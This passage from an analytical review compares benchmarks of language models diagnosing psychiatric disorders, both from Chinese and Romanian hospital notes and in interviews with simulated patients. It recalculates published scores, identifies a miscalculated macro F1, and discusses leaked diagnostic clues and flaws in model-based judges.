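The results by disorder are less even. The F1 scores below count close answers as correct.

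| ICD-10 block | Patients | GPT-4.0, exact match | GPT-4.0, F1 | GLM-4-Plus, F1 | GPT-3.5, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 Organic | 597 | 66.0% | 0.915 | 0.891 | 0.853 |
| F1 Substance-related | 243 | 85.6% | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.887 |
| F2 Schizophrenia and related | 2,470 | 77.2% | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.902 |
| F3 Mood | 3,646 | 75.1% | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.856 |
| F4 Anxiety and stress-related | 1,991 | 67.6% | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.851 |
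| F5 Eating disorders and others | 70 | 68.6% | 0.621 | 0.685 | 0.550 |
| F6 Personality | 86 | 68.6% | 0.626 | 0.529 | 0.388 |
| F7 Intellectual disabilities | 177 | 69.5% | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.684 |
| F8 Developmental | 8 | 100% | 0.471 | 0.571 | 0.269 |
| F9 Beginning in childhood | 635 | 44.9% | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.733 |

GPT-4.0 recognised all eight patients with developmental disorders such as autism, but it also gave that diagnosis to about 18 other patients (a precision of 0.308). Most of these other patients had a disorder from the F9 block, such as attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which shares many behaviours with developmental disorders.

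Its largest error was more ordinary. GPT-4.0's precision on mood disorders was 0.857, from which one can work out how often it diagnosed a mood disorder in somebody who had something else:

- mood patients recognised, exactly or nearly: 2,738 + 561 = 3,299
- all mood disorder diagnoses it gave: 3,299 ÷ 0.857 ≈ 3,850
- given to patients with another disorder: 3,850 − 3,299 ≈ 550

That is nearly half of its 1,190 wrong answers. Because 37% of patients on these wards have a mood disorder, leaning towards that diagnosis lowers a model's accuracy only a little. It would lower accuracy more in a clinic that mainly sees children or patients with anxiety.

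### Why adolescents scored lower

GPT-4.0's exact-match accuracy rose with age, from 61.0% for patients aged 17 or younger to 70.0% for young adults, 74.7% for the middle-aged and 78.9% for those aged 60 and over. GLM-4-Plus's accuracy varied more, from 53.7% to 79.5%. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because older patients have steadier symptoms, longer histories and fuller records, whereas young people's moods and behaviour fluctuate.

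For adolescents, there is a simpler explanation. The models did worst on disorders that begin in childhood, and most patients with those diagnoses are presumably under 18. If all 635 were, the sum for GPT-4.0 is:

- all adolescents: 1,148 of 1,881 correct = 61.0%
- childhood-onset disorders: 285 of 635 correct = 44.9%
- the remaining adolescents: 863 of 1,246 correct = 69.3%

If all 635 were adolescents, GPT-4.0 did about as well on the remaining adolescents as on young adults, and the gap comes from one block of diagnoses rather than from age. Some of the 635 may have been adults, so its score on the remaining adolescents could be somewhat lower. The mix of diagnoses doesn't explain why GPT-4.0 scored so well on older patients, because it scored below its own average on organic disorders such as dementia, which are most common in old age.

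### A macro F1 that does not add up

Sun and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.655 for GPT-4.0, 0.410 for GPT-3.5 and 0.712 for GLM-4-Plus, which would make the Chinese model the best of the three when rare and common disorders count equally. These figures look doubtful, however, because macro F1 is the plain average of the ten F1 scores in each column of the table above, and eight of GPT-3.5's ten scores are higher than its reported average.

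Adding up the columns shows that each model's published average is the sum of its ten scores divided by 12, 17 or 11, depending on the model, instead of by 10.

| Model | Sum of ten F1 scores | Published macro F1 | Divisor that gives it | Recalculated: sum ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.0 | 7.864 | 0.655 | 12 | 0.786 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 7.829 | 0.712 | 11 | 0.783 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.973 | 0.410 | 17 | 0.697 |

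In the recalculation, GLM-4-Plus no longer leads, and GPT-3.5 is behind by 9 points instead of 30. The ten scores themselves appear to be right, because they match the paper's averages without the tiny F8 block (0.821, 0.806 and 0.745).

A likely cause is that the statistical software treated every answer outside the ten blocks as an extra category with an F1 of 0. GPT-4.0's answers would then have included two extra categories, GLM-4-Plus's one and GPT-3.5's seven. Sun and colleagues report averages without F8 to address the instability caused by its having only eight patients. Dropping F8 raises GPT-4.0's average only from 0.786 to 0.821.

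### Choosing one of 77 codes

*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used fewer patients and asked for more detailed diagnoses. It included 100 inpatients from each of three hospitals, in Beijing, in Wuhu in central China, and in Dali in the south-west, where 62 of the 100 belonged to ethnic minorities. The records were longer than those Sun and colleagues used and included family history, past treatment, a physical examination and test results. The prompt listed 77 ICD-10 codes and asked for a diagnosis to the fourth character, such as F31.4 (bipolar disorder, currently severely depressed without psychotic symptoms).

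A model earned one mark for the correct full diagnostic code, half a mark if only the first three characters were right (F31 instead of F31.4), and nothing otherwise. Among 16 general-purpose models, GPT-4 scored highest with 56.06%, GLM-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed with 53.14% each, and the average was 48.54%. The margin of error on GPT-4's score is nearly 5 points, so its lead over the next two may be due to chance.

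The 56.06% is an average mark, and it does not mean that GPT-4 diagnosed 56% of the patients correctly. The paper also gives the standard deviation of the marks, a measure of their spread, as 40.41 points. Since the only possible marks are 0, 0.5 and 1, the two figures together reveal how often each occurred. Let x be the share of patients with a full mark and y the share with half a mark:

- average mark: x + 0.5y = 0.5606
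- average of the squared marks: x + 0.25y = 0.4041² + 0.5606² ≈ 0.4776
- subtracting: 0.25y ≈ 0.083, so y ≈ 0.33 and x ≈ 0.39

GPT-4 gave the complete correct diagnostic code for about 39% of patients, the right disorder with the wrong subtype for about 33%, and the wrong disorder for about 27%.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the models' diagnostic errors by cause. Misjudged symptoms accounted for 64%, typically because the model overlooked or misread psychotic symptoms, or confused depressive and manic symptoms in someone with bipolar disorder. Another 18% concerned the course of the illness, mainly whether a depression was the patient's first or a recurrence. Wrong severity made up 11%, and 6% of the answers were too unclear to count. Course and severity errors together made up less than a third, so difficulty with the finer distinctions in the code list explains only a small part of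 the errors.

A second task gave the models the same patients and an easier set of options. They had to pick the main diagnosis from 26 broader categories, add two alternatives and write out the reasons for and against. The average score for the main diagnosis was 48.42%, and no model did better than 53.33%. Yet on the longer list, GPT-4 had got the first three characters right for 73% of patients. Writing about the alternatives may have distracted the models, or the marking of the two tasks may have differed in some detail.

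### Recommending a drug

The models also did a medication task with the same records, ranking drugs from a list of 34. The reference standard was the patient's medication at discharge. On average, the models' first choice matched the hospital's for 10.64% of patients, and about a third of the drugs they named were on the discharge list.

These scores are very low, but agreement is a poor measure here because several drugs are often equally reasonable for the same patient, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their review of the errors is more informative. A third of the faulty recommendations conflicted with the patient's current state, such as an antidepressant for someone with marked manic symptoms, which can worsen the mania. Another 24% were overtreatment, and 14% did not account for treatments the patient had already tried.

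### Broad categories and specific disorders

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest general-purpose models in the three studies on MentalDx Bench, which the team built from 712 hospital records. This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who used the 9,923 records. Psychiatrists labelled each record under ICD-11, first with one of 16 categories and then with one of 76 disorders. The models received both lists and had to choose one entry from each. The paper prints its sample record and prompts in English, so the results are better evidence about differential diagnosis than about performance in Chinese.

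| Model | Right category | Right disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.76% | 59.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.37% | 55.20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.18% | 54.49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 83.15% | 52.67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.84% | 52.53% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.26% | 47.89% |
| Kimi K2 | 75.70% | 45.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.65% | 35.53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.51% | 33.57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.71% | 31.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.47% | 14.75% |

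The paper lists GPT-OSS-120B among the medical models, but OpenAI released it as a general-purpose model. The team tested 18 models plus its own domain-adapted model, MentalSeek-Dx, which a later section covers.

Every model scored at least 20 points lower on disorders than on categories. Qwen3-Max was the best at categories, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it by 7 points on disorders. The scores for each category show where the models had difficulty. The paper does not give the number of records beside these scores, but readers can infer it from the percentages.

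| Category | Records | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 97 | 40.2% | 38.1% | 45.4% |
| Neurocognitive disorders, such as dementia | 87 | 49.4% | 48.3% | 40.2% |
| Substance use and addictive behaviours | 85 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Anxiety disorders | 72 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 64 | 34.4% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
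| Obsessive-compulsive and related disorders | 40 | 87.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Eating disorders | 35 | 85.7% | 91.4% | 94.3% |
| Bodily distress | 20 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

The models did well on disorders with a conspicuous, distinctive sign, such as self-starvation or compulsive washing. They did badly on mood disorders and schizophrenia, the most common diagnoses on psychiatric wards. The team's list includes seven mood disorders, among them two types of bipolar disorder and both single-episode and recurrent depression. Most patients with these disorders look alike on the day of admission, and the details that distinguish the disorders are often in the patients' histories.

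Of the eight disorders, the models scored worst on bodily distress disorder, in which people are preoccupied with physical symptoms. GPT-5.1 recognised it in one of 20 records and Sonnet 4.5 in three, though the sample is small. The result matters for places where patients commonly bring physical complaints to the doctor first.

Twelve psychiatrists reviewed 360 wrong answers, 20 from each model. In 25% the model had noted the symptoms but drew the wrong conclusion, in 22% the right disorder was missing from its list of candidates, and in 21% it left out important symptoms. Another 7% were spelling mistakes, which counted as errors because the scoring program accepted only the exact name. These percentages weight weak and strong models equally, so the mix of errors for Sonnet 4.5 alone may be different.

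### Whether reasoning in steps helps

The three studies found different effects of step-by-step reasoning. In PsychBench, Wang and colleagues told the models to go through the ICD-10 criteria before answering, and the models' diagnostic scores fell. Medication scores also fell, with the match on first choice dropping from 10.65% to 9.15%. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models summarised past treatment accurately but sometimes recommended a drug they had just noted had not worked.

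Sun and colleagues tried a similar prompt on 200 of their patients, and accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. The margin of error with 200 patients is about 6 points, so the pilot can't show that the prompt helped.

MentalDx Bench included models trained to reason, which is different from prompting an ordinary model to reason. QwQ-32B named the right disorder for 47.89% of patients, against 33.57% for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same company with more than twice as many parameters and no such training. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, ranked second at naming disorders. These models differ in other ways too, so reasoning training may not explain the whole gap. The results are still a better guide to current models than those from *PsychBench*, whose 16 models date from 2024 or earlier.

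### Why the three best scores differ

| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | MentalDx Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,923 | 300 | 712 |
| Possible answers | Any, in the model's own words | 77 ICD-10 codes | 76 ICD-11 disorders |
| Credit for a near miss | None in the main score | Half a mark | None |
| Patients with mood disorders or schizophrenia and related disorders | 62% | At least 86% | 23% |
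| Reference standard | Discharge diagnosis | Hospital diagnosis, checked by an expert committee | New labels by two psychiatrists |
| Best general-purpose model | GPT-4.0, 71.7% | GPT-4, 56.06% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 59.69% |

Much of the gap between the first two columns comes from how detailed the answers had to be. GPT-4 gave the right three-character code for about 73% of the *PsychBench* patients, close to the 71.7% that Sun and colleagues report. In Sun and colleagues' study, most of the markers' examples of near misses are answers that named a whole group, such as "mood disorder" for a manic episode. It therefore seems that a model could earn full marks there without specifying the severity, though the paper does not state this explicitly.

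Changing the marking rule can affect a score as much as changing the model. If Sun and colleagues had given half marks for close answers, GPT-4.0 would have scored 79.9% (71.7 + 16.3 ÷ 2). If Wang and colleagues had required the full code, GPT-4 would have scored about 39%.

Differences in case mix explain most of the remaining gap. MentalDx Bench spreads its records across disorders to keep common ones from dominating as they do on real wards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly diagnosed 61 of the 161 patients (38%) with mood disorders, schizophrenia or related conditions, and 66% of everyone else. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4.0 correctly diagnosed 76% of patients in the same two diagnostic groups, but the older model is unlikely to be better at diagnosis. Most psychotic patients on an ordinary ward have schizophrenia, so a model that gives that diagnosis whenever a record mentions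 delusions will usually be right. In MentalDx Bench, the same habit produces wrong answers for patients with schizoaffective disorder, delusional disorder or a brief psychosis.

The first kind of score is closer to what a hospital would see from day to day, while the second better reflects what a psychiatrist would want help with, since few need it for a typical case of schizophrenia. Sun and colleagues and the MentalDx Bench team both excluded patients with unclear diagnoses, and the MentalDx Bench team also excluded anyone with more than one disorder, so in this respect both tests are easier than practice.

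### Notes that do not contain the answer

The MentalDx Bench paper prints one record in full. A 39-year-old woman has had low mood and poor sleep for six days, sleeping about five hours a night. This is her fourth admission. She has no hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and she has a family history of depression and bipolar disorder. The reference diagnosis is recurrent depressive disorder. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, answered bipolar disorder type II, largely because of the family history. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that this was a single depressive episode, and the paper faults it for ignoring her earlier admissions for depression.

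The record, however, doesn't give the reasons for those admissions. It also lists only two symptoms over six days, while ICD-11 requires five of ten symptoms for at least two weeks to diagnose a depressive episode. The diagnosis is probably correct, because the doctors knew more than they wrote down, but the record alone doesn't support it. A cautious reader would have answered that the notes were insufficient, but the test didn't allow that answer.

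Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark around this problem in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, using 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. They discarded the hospital's diagnoses because its doctors had met the patients and may have relied on information missing from the notes. Two psychiatrists then reassessed each case from the anonymised text, either making a diagnosis or declaring the information insufficient, and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

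The two psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and 9% were insufficient, and they disagreed about the remaining 10%. The researchers had already selected notes with stable diagnoses and enough clinical detail, so the share of insufficient notes in an ordinary archive is probably higher. For notes that both psychiatrists considered sufficient, they chose the same full ICD-10 code in 79.9% of cases, the same three-character code in 81.0% and the same broad group in 89.5%.

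These figures put a rough ceiling on scores in any test of this kind. If two competent psychiatrists reading the same good notes agree on the code four times out of five, a model as good as either of them would score around 80% against the other. Sun and colleagues did not have psychiatrists diagnose from their notes, so they could not say how close 71.7% is to the ceiling for their records.

Presacan and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When one prompt told the models to give a diagnosis only if the evidence was sufficient, most of them still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes psychiatrists had found insufficient. Such instructions reduced premature diagnoses compared with prompts that didn't mention abstaining, but the models also left more patients with adequate notes undiagnosed.

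In another version of the test, the models saw the notes one part at a time, starting with the symptoms at admission, and could request more before making a diagnosis. They rarely did so unless the prompt suggested it, and diagnoses made too early were less accurate than those made with enough evidence. Sun and colleagues' one-sentence prompt, which asks for the most likely diagnosis, would not reveal this tendency to diagnose too early.

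### Records in other languages

There is little evidence from real records in languages other than Chinese. Presacan and colleagues used notes on Romanian patients, but they translated the notes into English with a model running on their own computers and ran every test on the translations. The study therefore shows how models handle a Romanian hospital's patients and note-writing style, but not whether they would do as well in Romanian.

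Privacy is a large part of the reason for the shortage. Presacan and colleagues published only the anonymised English notes. Sun and colleagues removed names and addresses from their records before sending them to the companies' servers. When they checked 500 of the records by hand, 7 contained details that might indirectly identify someone. At that rate, about 130 of the unchecked records would have contained such details too.

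Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, used a much larger set of Spanish text. It contained 145,513 short descriptions of diagnoses by clinicians in a Spanish hospital group, and experts had assigned one or more of 85 standard diagnosis codes to 79,048 of them. The best model, a small one that the researchers trained further on this material, reached a micro F1 of 0.866. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so it mostly reflects performance on the common codes, and 29 codes made up 80% of the labels.

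The task was to code a diagnosis that a clinician had already made, which is much easier than making one. Hospitals need this coding done, and a program that does it well would save clerical time. But the score doesn't measure whether a model could have reached the diagnosis from the symptoms. The same limit applies to the studies above for any record that still contains its diagnosis in some form.

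### Clues in the notes

Sun and colleagues worried that a model could guess the diagnosis from either of two of the drug names they had left in the notes, without considering the symptoms. Lithium points to bipolar disorder, and clozapine mostly goes to people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped.

They read through a sample of right and wrong answers and found no phrase or drug that consistently gave the diagnosis away. Most of the drugs in the notes were antidepressants and antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for several disorders. They conclude that the effect was probably small. A simple sum supports them up to a point. Suppose that one note in ten gave the answer away and that GPT-4.0 got 95% of those right. Its accuracy on the others would be:

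- (71.7 − 0.10 × 95) ÷ 0.90 = 69.1%

If three in ten notes contained such clues, the figure would be 61.7%. Nobody has counted these notes, so the true effect is unknown. Sun and colleagues recommend that future work test it directly by deleting all drug names and running the models again.

The clues seem to matter more for some patients than for others. People who have been ill for years have more treatment on record, which may be one reason scores were so high for older patients. The *PsychBench* notes are even more likely to contain such clues, because they include a section on past treatment and half of the patients in Beijing and Wuhu had been ill for four years or more. In the benchmark's medication task, the models readily picked up drug names from the record, even those of drugs that had failed.

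Models are less likely to have seen these hospital notes in training than the exam questions, because the notes were private until researchers released them. The *PsychBench* cases, MentalDx Bench and the Romanian notes are now open to anyone, so high scores from future models on these sets will be harder to trust.

Deleting drug names would not remove the psychiatrist's own contribution, which includes the choice of words. In the sample record, the psychiatrist, not the patient, chose the terms "flat affect" and "no formal thought disorder" after watching her face and listening to how well her sentences connected. Psychiatrists use these terms because they separate one diagnosis from another. Symptoms recorded as absent are also informative, since a doctor who notes that there were no hallucinations was considering a psychosis.

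Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the history in their notes may contain such leanings. The question and answer are also linked because the same hospital wrote the admission note and made the discharge diagnosis. If the admitting psychiatrist misjudged a patient, the error could affect the note, the treatment and the final diagnosis, and a model that repeated it would be marked correct.

The notes can also put a model at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues used only what was known at admission, while the reference standard drew on the whole stay. Someone who arrives depressed and becomes manic in the third week will leave with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which no one could have been sure of from the first day's notes. These studies can't show how far the two effects cancel out, but the effects matter for different uses of a model. A psychiatrist who wants a second opinion on a finished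 note would get roughly the performance measured here. A general doctor with no psychiatric training would have to write the note first and might get much worse results.

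## Interviews with simulated patients

A model that reads a hospital note benefits from the questions a psychiatrist has already asked. In a consultation, it would start from one complaint and have to choose every question itself. For example, people who come in depressed rarely think to mention a fortnight two years ago when they barely slept and felt wonderful. A model that doesn't ask about such periods can miss bipolar disorder, even if it knows the criteria well.

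Few patients would agree to be interviewed by a dozen untested models, so researchers who want to compare models on the same cases have a language model play the patient. It answers questions based on a case record and can be interviewed any number of times, but the results then depend both on how well the tested model asks questions and on how well the other model imitates a patient.

### How LingxiDiagBench works

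The most detailed test of this kind in Chinese is *LingxiDiagBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the Xu and colleagues who tested 15 models on the counsellor exam. The team recorded consultations with about 4,500 outpatients at the Shanghai Mental Health Center in 2023 and 2024, and kept 1,709 cases with a well-annotated medical record and a checked transcript.

Because the real cases are private, the team generated 16,000 artificial ones to match them. A program identified which ages, complaints, histories and diagnoses occurred together, then drew new records in the same proportions. Depressive episodes make up 34.8% of the artificial cases and 35.2% of the real ones. Ages match less closely, as 7.7% of the artificial patients are 18 or younger, compared with 0.8% of the real ones.

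The benchmark uses several agents, which are language models with a role and instructions. The patient agent receives a record and answers the doctor's questions. Its instructions call for short, plain replies and forbid it to volunteer information. The doctor agent asks the questions, following one of four strategies:

- free-form, in which the model acts as a senior psychiatrist with no further guidance
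- symptom tree, in which it works through a fixed tree of symptoms
- guided, in which it follows five phases based on American Psychiatric Association guidance: screening, assessment, deeper questions, suicide risk and closing
- guided with retrieval, in which a program also looks up the diagnostic guidelines for the three likeliest disorders and adds them to the prompt before the next question

A diagnosis agent then reads the whole conversation and names the disorder. In the dynamic test, the model under test plays the doctor and makes the diagnosis, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B plays every patient. In the static test, the model only makes the diagnosis, based on a finished conversation from the artificial set. Both tests have three levels of difficulty. The two-way task is to tell depression from anxiety in patients who have only one of them. The four-way task adds "both" and "something else".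 The twelve-way task uses ten groups of ICD-10 disorders plus counselling and "others", and a patient may have more than one diagnosis.

### Diagnosis from finished conversations

The team tested 13 language models on the same 1,000 artificial conversations, without giving them worked examples. It also trained three older kinds of classifier that rely only on word counts, with more weight on words that are rare across the whole set. The table shows five of the language models and two of the classifiers.

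| Method | Two-way | Four-way | Twelve-way, exact match | Twelve-way, first answer right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 75.3% | 47.6% | 26.8% | 49.6% | 0.533 |
| Word counts, random forest | 75.1% | 47.9% | 31.5% | 37.7% | 0.458 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 84.1% | 47.0% | 35.1% | 46.5% | 0.521 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.5% | 44.4% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 0.516 |
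| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 42.2% | 17.2% | 49.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 80.3% | 43.4% | 40.9% | 48.7% | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.5% | 40.8% | 1.2% | 45.9% | 0.473 |

A word-counting classifier scored highest, but the comparison favoured the classifiers. They trained on 14,000 labelled conversations that the language models did not have, with another 1,000 set aside for checking and 1,000 for testing. From the training conversations, the classifiers could learn how common each diagnosis was, how the clinic used its codes, and any recurring wording from the program that wrote the conversations.

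The overall score also favours the word counter. It is the unweighted average of eleven figures, including how often the right diagnosis is among a method's first three answers. The prompt told the language models to give one code in most cases and never more than two, so they had little chance to raise their score with further guesses. Logistic regression scored 64.5% on this measure and Grok 49.5%. When this measure is left out, their overall scores are almost equal, at 0.522 and 0.523.

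The two-way task separates the methods better. Judging from the published F1 scores, about 71% of these patients had the more common condition, presumably depression. The word-counting methods scored 74% to 75%, barely better than always choosing that condition, whereas Gemini clearly beat that baseline.

Exact match on the twelve-way task depends heavily on how many codes a model gives. Qwen3-8B put a correct diagnosis first for 45.9% of patients, but its complete answer was right for only 1.2%, probably because it nearly always added a second diagnosis. According to the team's June 2026 summary of *LingxiDiagBench*, training this model on the artificial cases raised its exact match on the real transcripts from 4.1% to 41.4%. Before training, its first diagnosis was already correct for 51.2% of the real patients, so much of the gain must have come from learning to give only one code.

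On the real transcripts, the word-counting methods no longer led overall. The best of them scored 0.494, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.548. Baichuan's medical models did not stand out from the general-purpose ones on either set.

### When the model asks the questions

In the dynamic test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best score on the two-way task (92.3%), and Grok had the best scores on the four-way task (43.0%) and the twelve-way task (28.5%). All three scores came from the strategy with retrieval. The last column shows the overall score, averaged over all 13 models.

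| Strategy | Best two-way | Best four-way | Best twelve-way, exact match | Best twelve-way, first answer right | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 88.6% | 36.0% | 25.5% | 30.0% | 34.0 |
| Symptom tree | 88.6% | 31.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% | 33.9 |
| Guided | 88.5% | 34.5% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 35.3 |
| Guided with retrieval | 92.3% | 43.0% | 28.5% | 37.5% | 37.9 |

Adding retrieval to the guided strategy raised the overall scores of 11 of the 13 models, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The two exceptions were small versions of Qwen3, which may have handled the extra text poorly.

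The LingxiDiagBench team never states how many interviews it ran, but the scores give it away. Every accuracy figure for the four-way and twelve-way tasks is a multiple of 0.5%, as it would be with 200 patients. DeepSeek's two-way scores fit 52 patients, 40 with one condition and 12 with the other, of whom it recognised 37 and 11:

- accuracy: (37 + 11) ÷ 52 = 92.3%
- F1 for the commoner condition: 2 × 37 ÷ (2 × 37 + 4) = 0.949
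- F1 for the rarer condition: 2 × 11 ÷ (2 × 11 + 4) = 0.846
- macro F1: (0.949 + 0.846) ÷ 2 = 0.897, the published figure
- majority baseline: 40 ÷ 52 = 76.9%

Some other models' two-way scores fit 44 patients instead. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points on both the 92.3% and the 43.0%. DeepSeek's result is also the best of 52 combinations of model and strategy, which inflates it. The result is good evidence that a strong model can tell plain depression from plain anxiety after an interview. It is no evidence that interviewing works better than reading, although the best static score was lower.

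In the twelve-way test, Grok's first answer was right for 75 of 200 patients (37.5%, with a margin of error of 6.7 points). Always answering "depressive episode" would be right for about 35%, if the 200 patients have the same mix of diagnoses as the full set. Grok's result, the best of 52 combinations, is therefore indistinguishable from this baseline, and the other 51 all fell below it.

### Whether poor questioning explains the drop

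The team concludes from the gap between static and dynamic scores that the models gathered information badly and so made worse diagnoses. That may be true, but Qwen3-32B's results in the two tests suggest that it doesn't fully explain the gap. Qwen3-32B produced the static conversations by interviewing the simulated patients with the guided strategy, and in the dynamic test it did much the same thing with the same kind of patient. If questioning were the only difference between the two tests, its diagnoses should have been about equally good in both.

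The model's first answer was right for 47.0% of patients in the static test and 34.0% in the dynamic one. The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points. The team edited the static conversations to remove inconsistencies, which may have made the symptoms clearer. The 200 dynamic patients may also have been harder to diagnose than average. Measuring how much questioning alone lowers accuracy would require giving several models the same unedited transcript and then having each interview that patient.

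### Models as judges

Reading thousands of interviews would take psychiatrists months, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate them. It gave each interview five marks from 1 to 6. The correlation between the average mark and the diagnostic score was 0.43, and the team infers that good questioning alone does not ensure a correct diagnosis. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in diagnostic scores that goes along with the marks:

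0.43² ≈ 0.18

Some of the remaining 82% is due to chance, since each diagnostic score rests on so few patients. The rubric is a larger problem. The researchers describe the criteria as information completeness, depth of symptom exploration, differential diagnosis, risk assessment and communication. But in the prompt in their appendix, they ask GPT-4o to rate an AI therapist's conversation with a member of a mental health programme on clinical competence, ethical conduct, understanding of the person's input, the therapeutic relationship and natural communication. A doctor agent could do well on most of the prompt's criteria without asking about mania.

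With the guided strategy, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, got the second-highest mark for bedside manner from GPT-4o but the lowest diagnostic score of the 13 models. It may have been pleasant and thorough but asked about the wrong things, or it may have interviewed well and then misinterpreted the transcript. The bedside-manner mark doesn't show which happened.

### How realistic the patients are

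Three smaller models rated the simulated patients from 1 to 5 on six criteria: consistency with the record, admitting not knowing things, brevity, not volunteering information, emotional restraint and unpolished language. The best patient agent, the Qwen3-32B version, averaged 4.67, compared with 4.30 for the real patients' transcripts.

When simulated patients score higher than real ones, the scores reflect the scale more than the quality of the simulation. The judges' prompt repeats guidance from the patient agent's prompt. The agent's prompt recommends rough words such as "annoyed" and "tired" and warns against phrases like "heart feels pressed down", and the judges' prompt lists the same words as signs of a human and the same phrase as a sign of a machine. An agent that follows its instructions will therefore score well, whereas real patients had no instructions. The judges also had to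 treat replies of 30 or more characters as too long and therefore artificial, but patients' replies averaged 35.8 characters in the hospital conversations that Wan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used for comparison in *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*.

The warning against "heart feels pressed down" is especially unfortunate in a Chinese benchmark, because it keeps the simulator from describing distress in bodily terms, which a test in the local language should cover.

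The patient agent's prompt also names the patient's diagnosis, so the agent might fill gaps in the record with textbook symptoms of that disorder. The judges were told not to deduct marks for plausible additions.

The team repeated the interviews with a patient agent that was based on real records and could draw on the real conversations. The best twelve-way score rose to 47.0%, achieved by Qwen3-32B with the symptom tree, which had scored 26.5% on artificial patients. The 47.0% should be compared with the 37.5% above, not the 28.5%, because the scoring on real records evidently counted a single code, as exact match and "first answer right" are identical in every row of the results. The team suggests that scores rose because real cases have more typical symptoms. Artificial records, which are assembled from statistics, may also be less coherent than a real person's history. Retrieval no longer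 helped reliably on the real records, as it raised the overall score of three models and lowered that of three others.

### D4, MDD-5k and PsyCoTalk

Other Chinese teams have published conversations but no live patient agent. D4, from 2022, has 1,339 conversations about depression, which paid annotators acted out under psychiatrists' supervision. Researchers mostly use it as a static test. For example, *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models read each conversation and grade the depression from 0 to 5.

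Yin, Li and colleagues built a broader set, *MDD-5k*, from 1,000 real cases from the same Shanghai hospital. It has five conversations for each case, 5,000 in all, and covers more than 25 disorders. To make the five differ, a model invented a different life event for each, such as a humiliating talk with a head teacher. The doctor agent worked through a tree of topics based on a standard clinical interview. The symptom-tree strategy in LingxiDiagBench comes from this method.

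PsyCoTalk, by Wan and colleagues, contains 3,000 Chinese conversations with simulated patients who have combinations of depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Models wrote the 502 underlying patient records from the posts of Reddit users who said they had more than one diagnosis, so the patients are not Chinese.

The two teams disagree about which conversations are realistic, and each team's dataset scored higher than the older ones in its own evaluation. Yin and colleagues had three psychiatrists and two data specialists rate samples without knowing their origin. MDD-5k scored 8.8 out of 10 for similarity to real consultations, and D4 scored 7.2. Wan and colleagues showed five psychiatrists short excerpts and asked whether each was real. On a ten-point scale, the real conversations scored 6, PsyCoTalk 5, D4 4 and MDD-5k 1.

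The contradiction probably arises partly because Yin and colleagues evaluated 100 conversations that they had generated with GPT-4o, while an older Qwen model wrote the other 4,900. The excerpts that Wan and colleagues drew from MDD-5k would mostly have come from the Qwen part. Length may also have revealed that they were simulated, since patients in MDD-5k speak 163 characters at a time. The real conversations' score of 6 shows that psychiatrists often mistake a real patient for a machine when they see only two exchanges.

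PsyCoTalk also came with a diagnostic test, in which a model had to name all of a patient's disorders and no others. Qwen2.5-72B managed this for 22% of patients with no examples, and for 31% when a program led it through the standard interview step by step. Wan and colleagues call the gain significant, and with thousands of conversations it is. But the records themselves supply a baseline:

- always answering "anxiety and depression": 141 of 502 records = 28%
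- always including depression: 447 of 502 records, so F1 = 0.94

The guided system's F1 was 0.92 for depression, 0.81 for anxiety and 0.40 for bipolar disorder. Always answering yes would give 0.84 for anxiety and 0.43 for bipolar disorder. The system did slightly better than a fixed answer only for ADHD, at 0.64 against 0.61. The interview structure made the model more orderly, but these results don't show that it could recognise who had which disorder.

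### Patients who agree with the doctor

A fluent simulated patient can still give inconsistent answers. If the interviewer asks, "You mentioned your medication earlier?", a model that tends to agree may confirm a drug that is not in its record. If the same happens with symptoms, the interviewer gains or loses marks for symptoms that its own questions introduced.

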